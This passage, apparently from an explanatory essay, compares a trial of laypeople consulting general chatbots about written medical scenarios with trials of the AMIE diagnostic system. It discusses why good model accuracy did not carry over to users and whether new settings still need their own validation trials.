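Every version of AMIE conducts the interview and writes the diagnosis itself. The trial by Bean and colleagues studied a much more common situation, in which a person with no medical training opens a general chatbot and decides what to ask. Participants read written medical scenarios, then had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home.

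The researchers also gave the written cases directly to the models:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the group without one. The models had the necessary knowledge, so their failure to help must have come mostly from the conversation.

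Some of the problem arose because people gave incomplete accounts and the models didn't ask for the rest. Two participants described much the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

More information was lost when people read the chatbots' answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds or more of the conversations, but they usually mentioned others too, and many people then wrote down the wrong one or none. These people needed the chatbot to tell them which possibility mattered most and what to do about it, more than they needed a better list of diagnoses.

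AMIE is designed to address the problem of patients leaving out symptoms by asking about them. Its trials provide much less evidence about whether patients understand its conclusions, because the researchers scored AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, not what patients believed afterwards. In Boston, a physician talked to every patient after the chat and could clear up misunderstandings. If people used AMIE at home without this conversation, its 90% accuracy with real patients could overstate how many would correctly understand what might be wrong with them.

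The participants weren't ill themselves, which probably affected the results in both directions. A person in pain may forget details out of fear, but they know how the pain feels and have a strong reason to keep asking questions. Real patients may also make less effort with a machine, an effect that actors with a script would hardly show. Nagda and colleagues cite an experiment by Reis and colleagues in which people who believed they were writing to a chatbot described their symptoms less well than people who believed they were writing to a physician.

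### Separate trials or stronger models

One could conclude from this either that every new setting needs its own validation trial, with the patients, communication channel and rules in question, or that general models are improving so fast that fitting a system to its setting matters less every year.

AMIE's history supports relying on stronger models, at least where training is concerned. The first version needed extensive medical training, but Saab and colleagues found that such training helped little with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Boston version did not use it. In simulations, a newer Gemini model with a short prompt also outperformed the specialised system that plans care over several visits, although that same Gemini model graded the results.

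The software around the model still mattered. In simulated video consultations, the three agents together scored 87%, while the Talker alone scored 71%. Nagda and colleagues' redesign also beat the older, slower video system, even after they gave that system a newer model. Future models that can listen, think and speak at the same time may make the redesign unnecessary too.

Different evidence supports separate trials. GPT-4o and the other chatbots were very good at the written cases that Bean and colleagues used, but people who used them got almost none of the benefit, which no test of the models alone would have revealed. No one would have guessed from AMIE's 98% on clinical documents that it would score only 28% on ECGs.

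The physicians' results also depend on the setting. If their history taking improves by 20 points when they talk instead of type, AMIE's lead in a text trial doesn't predict its lead on the telephone, however good AMIE becomes. Similarly, AMIE's lead in a trial where physicians must follow a rule they have never worked under doesn't predict its lead without that rule.

These two conclusions are compatible. Better models will probably need less adapting to each setting, but somebody still has to test whether they work there. So far, the surprises have been large enough to justify the expense of testing.

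Two experiments could change this view. The first would repeat the trial by Bean and colleagues with a current model, to see whether people using it now do nearly as well as the model does alone. The chatbots in the original trial are several generations old, and current ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. The second would offer AMIE to real patients with limited English, by text and by voice with an interpreter on hand, and compare its diagnoses with those it makes for fluent speakers. If both gaps closed without any special preparation, it would be reasonable to ask for fewer separate trials.
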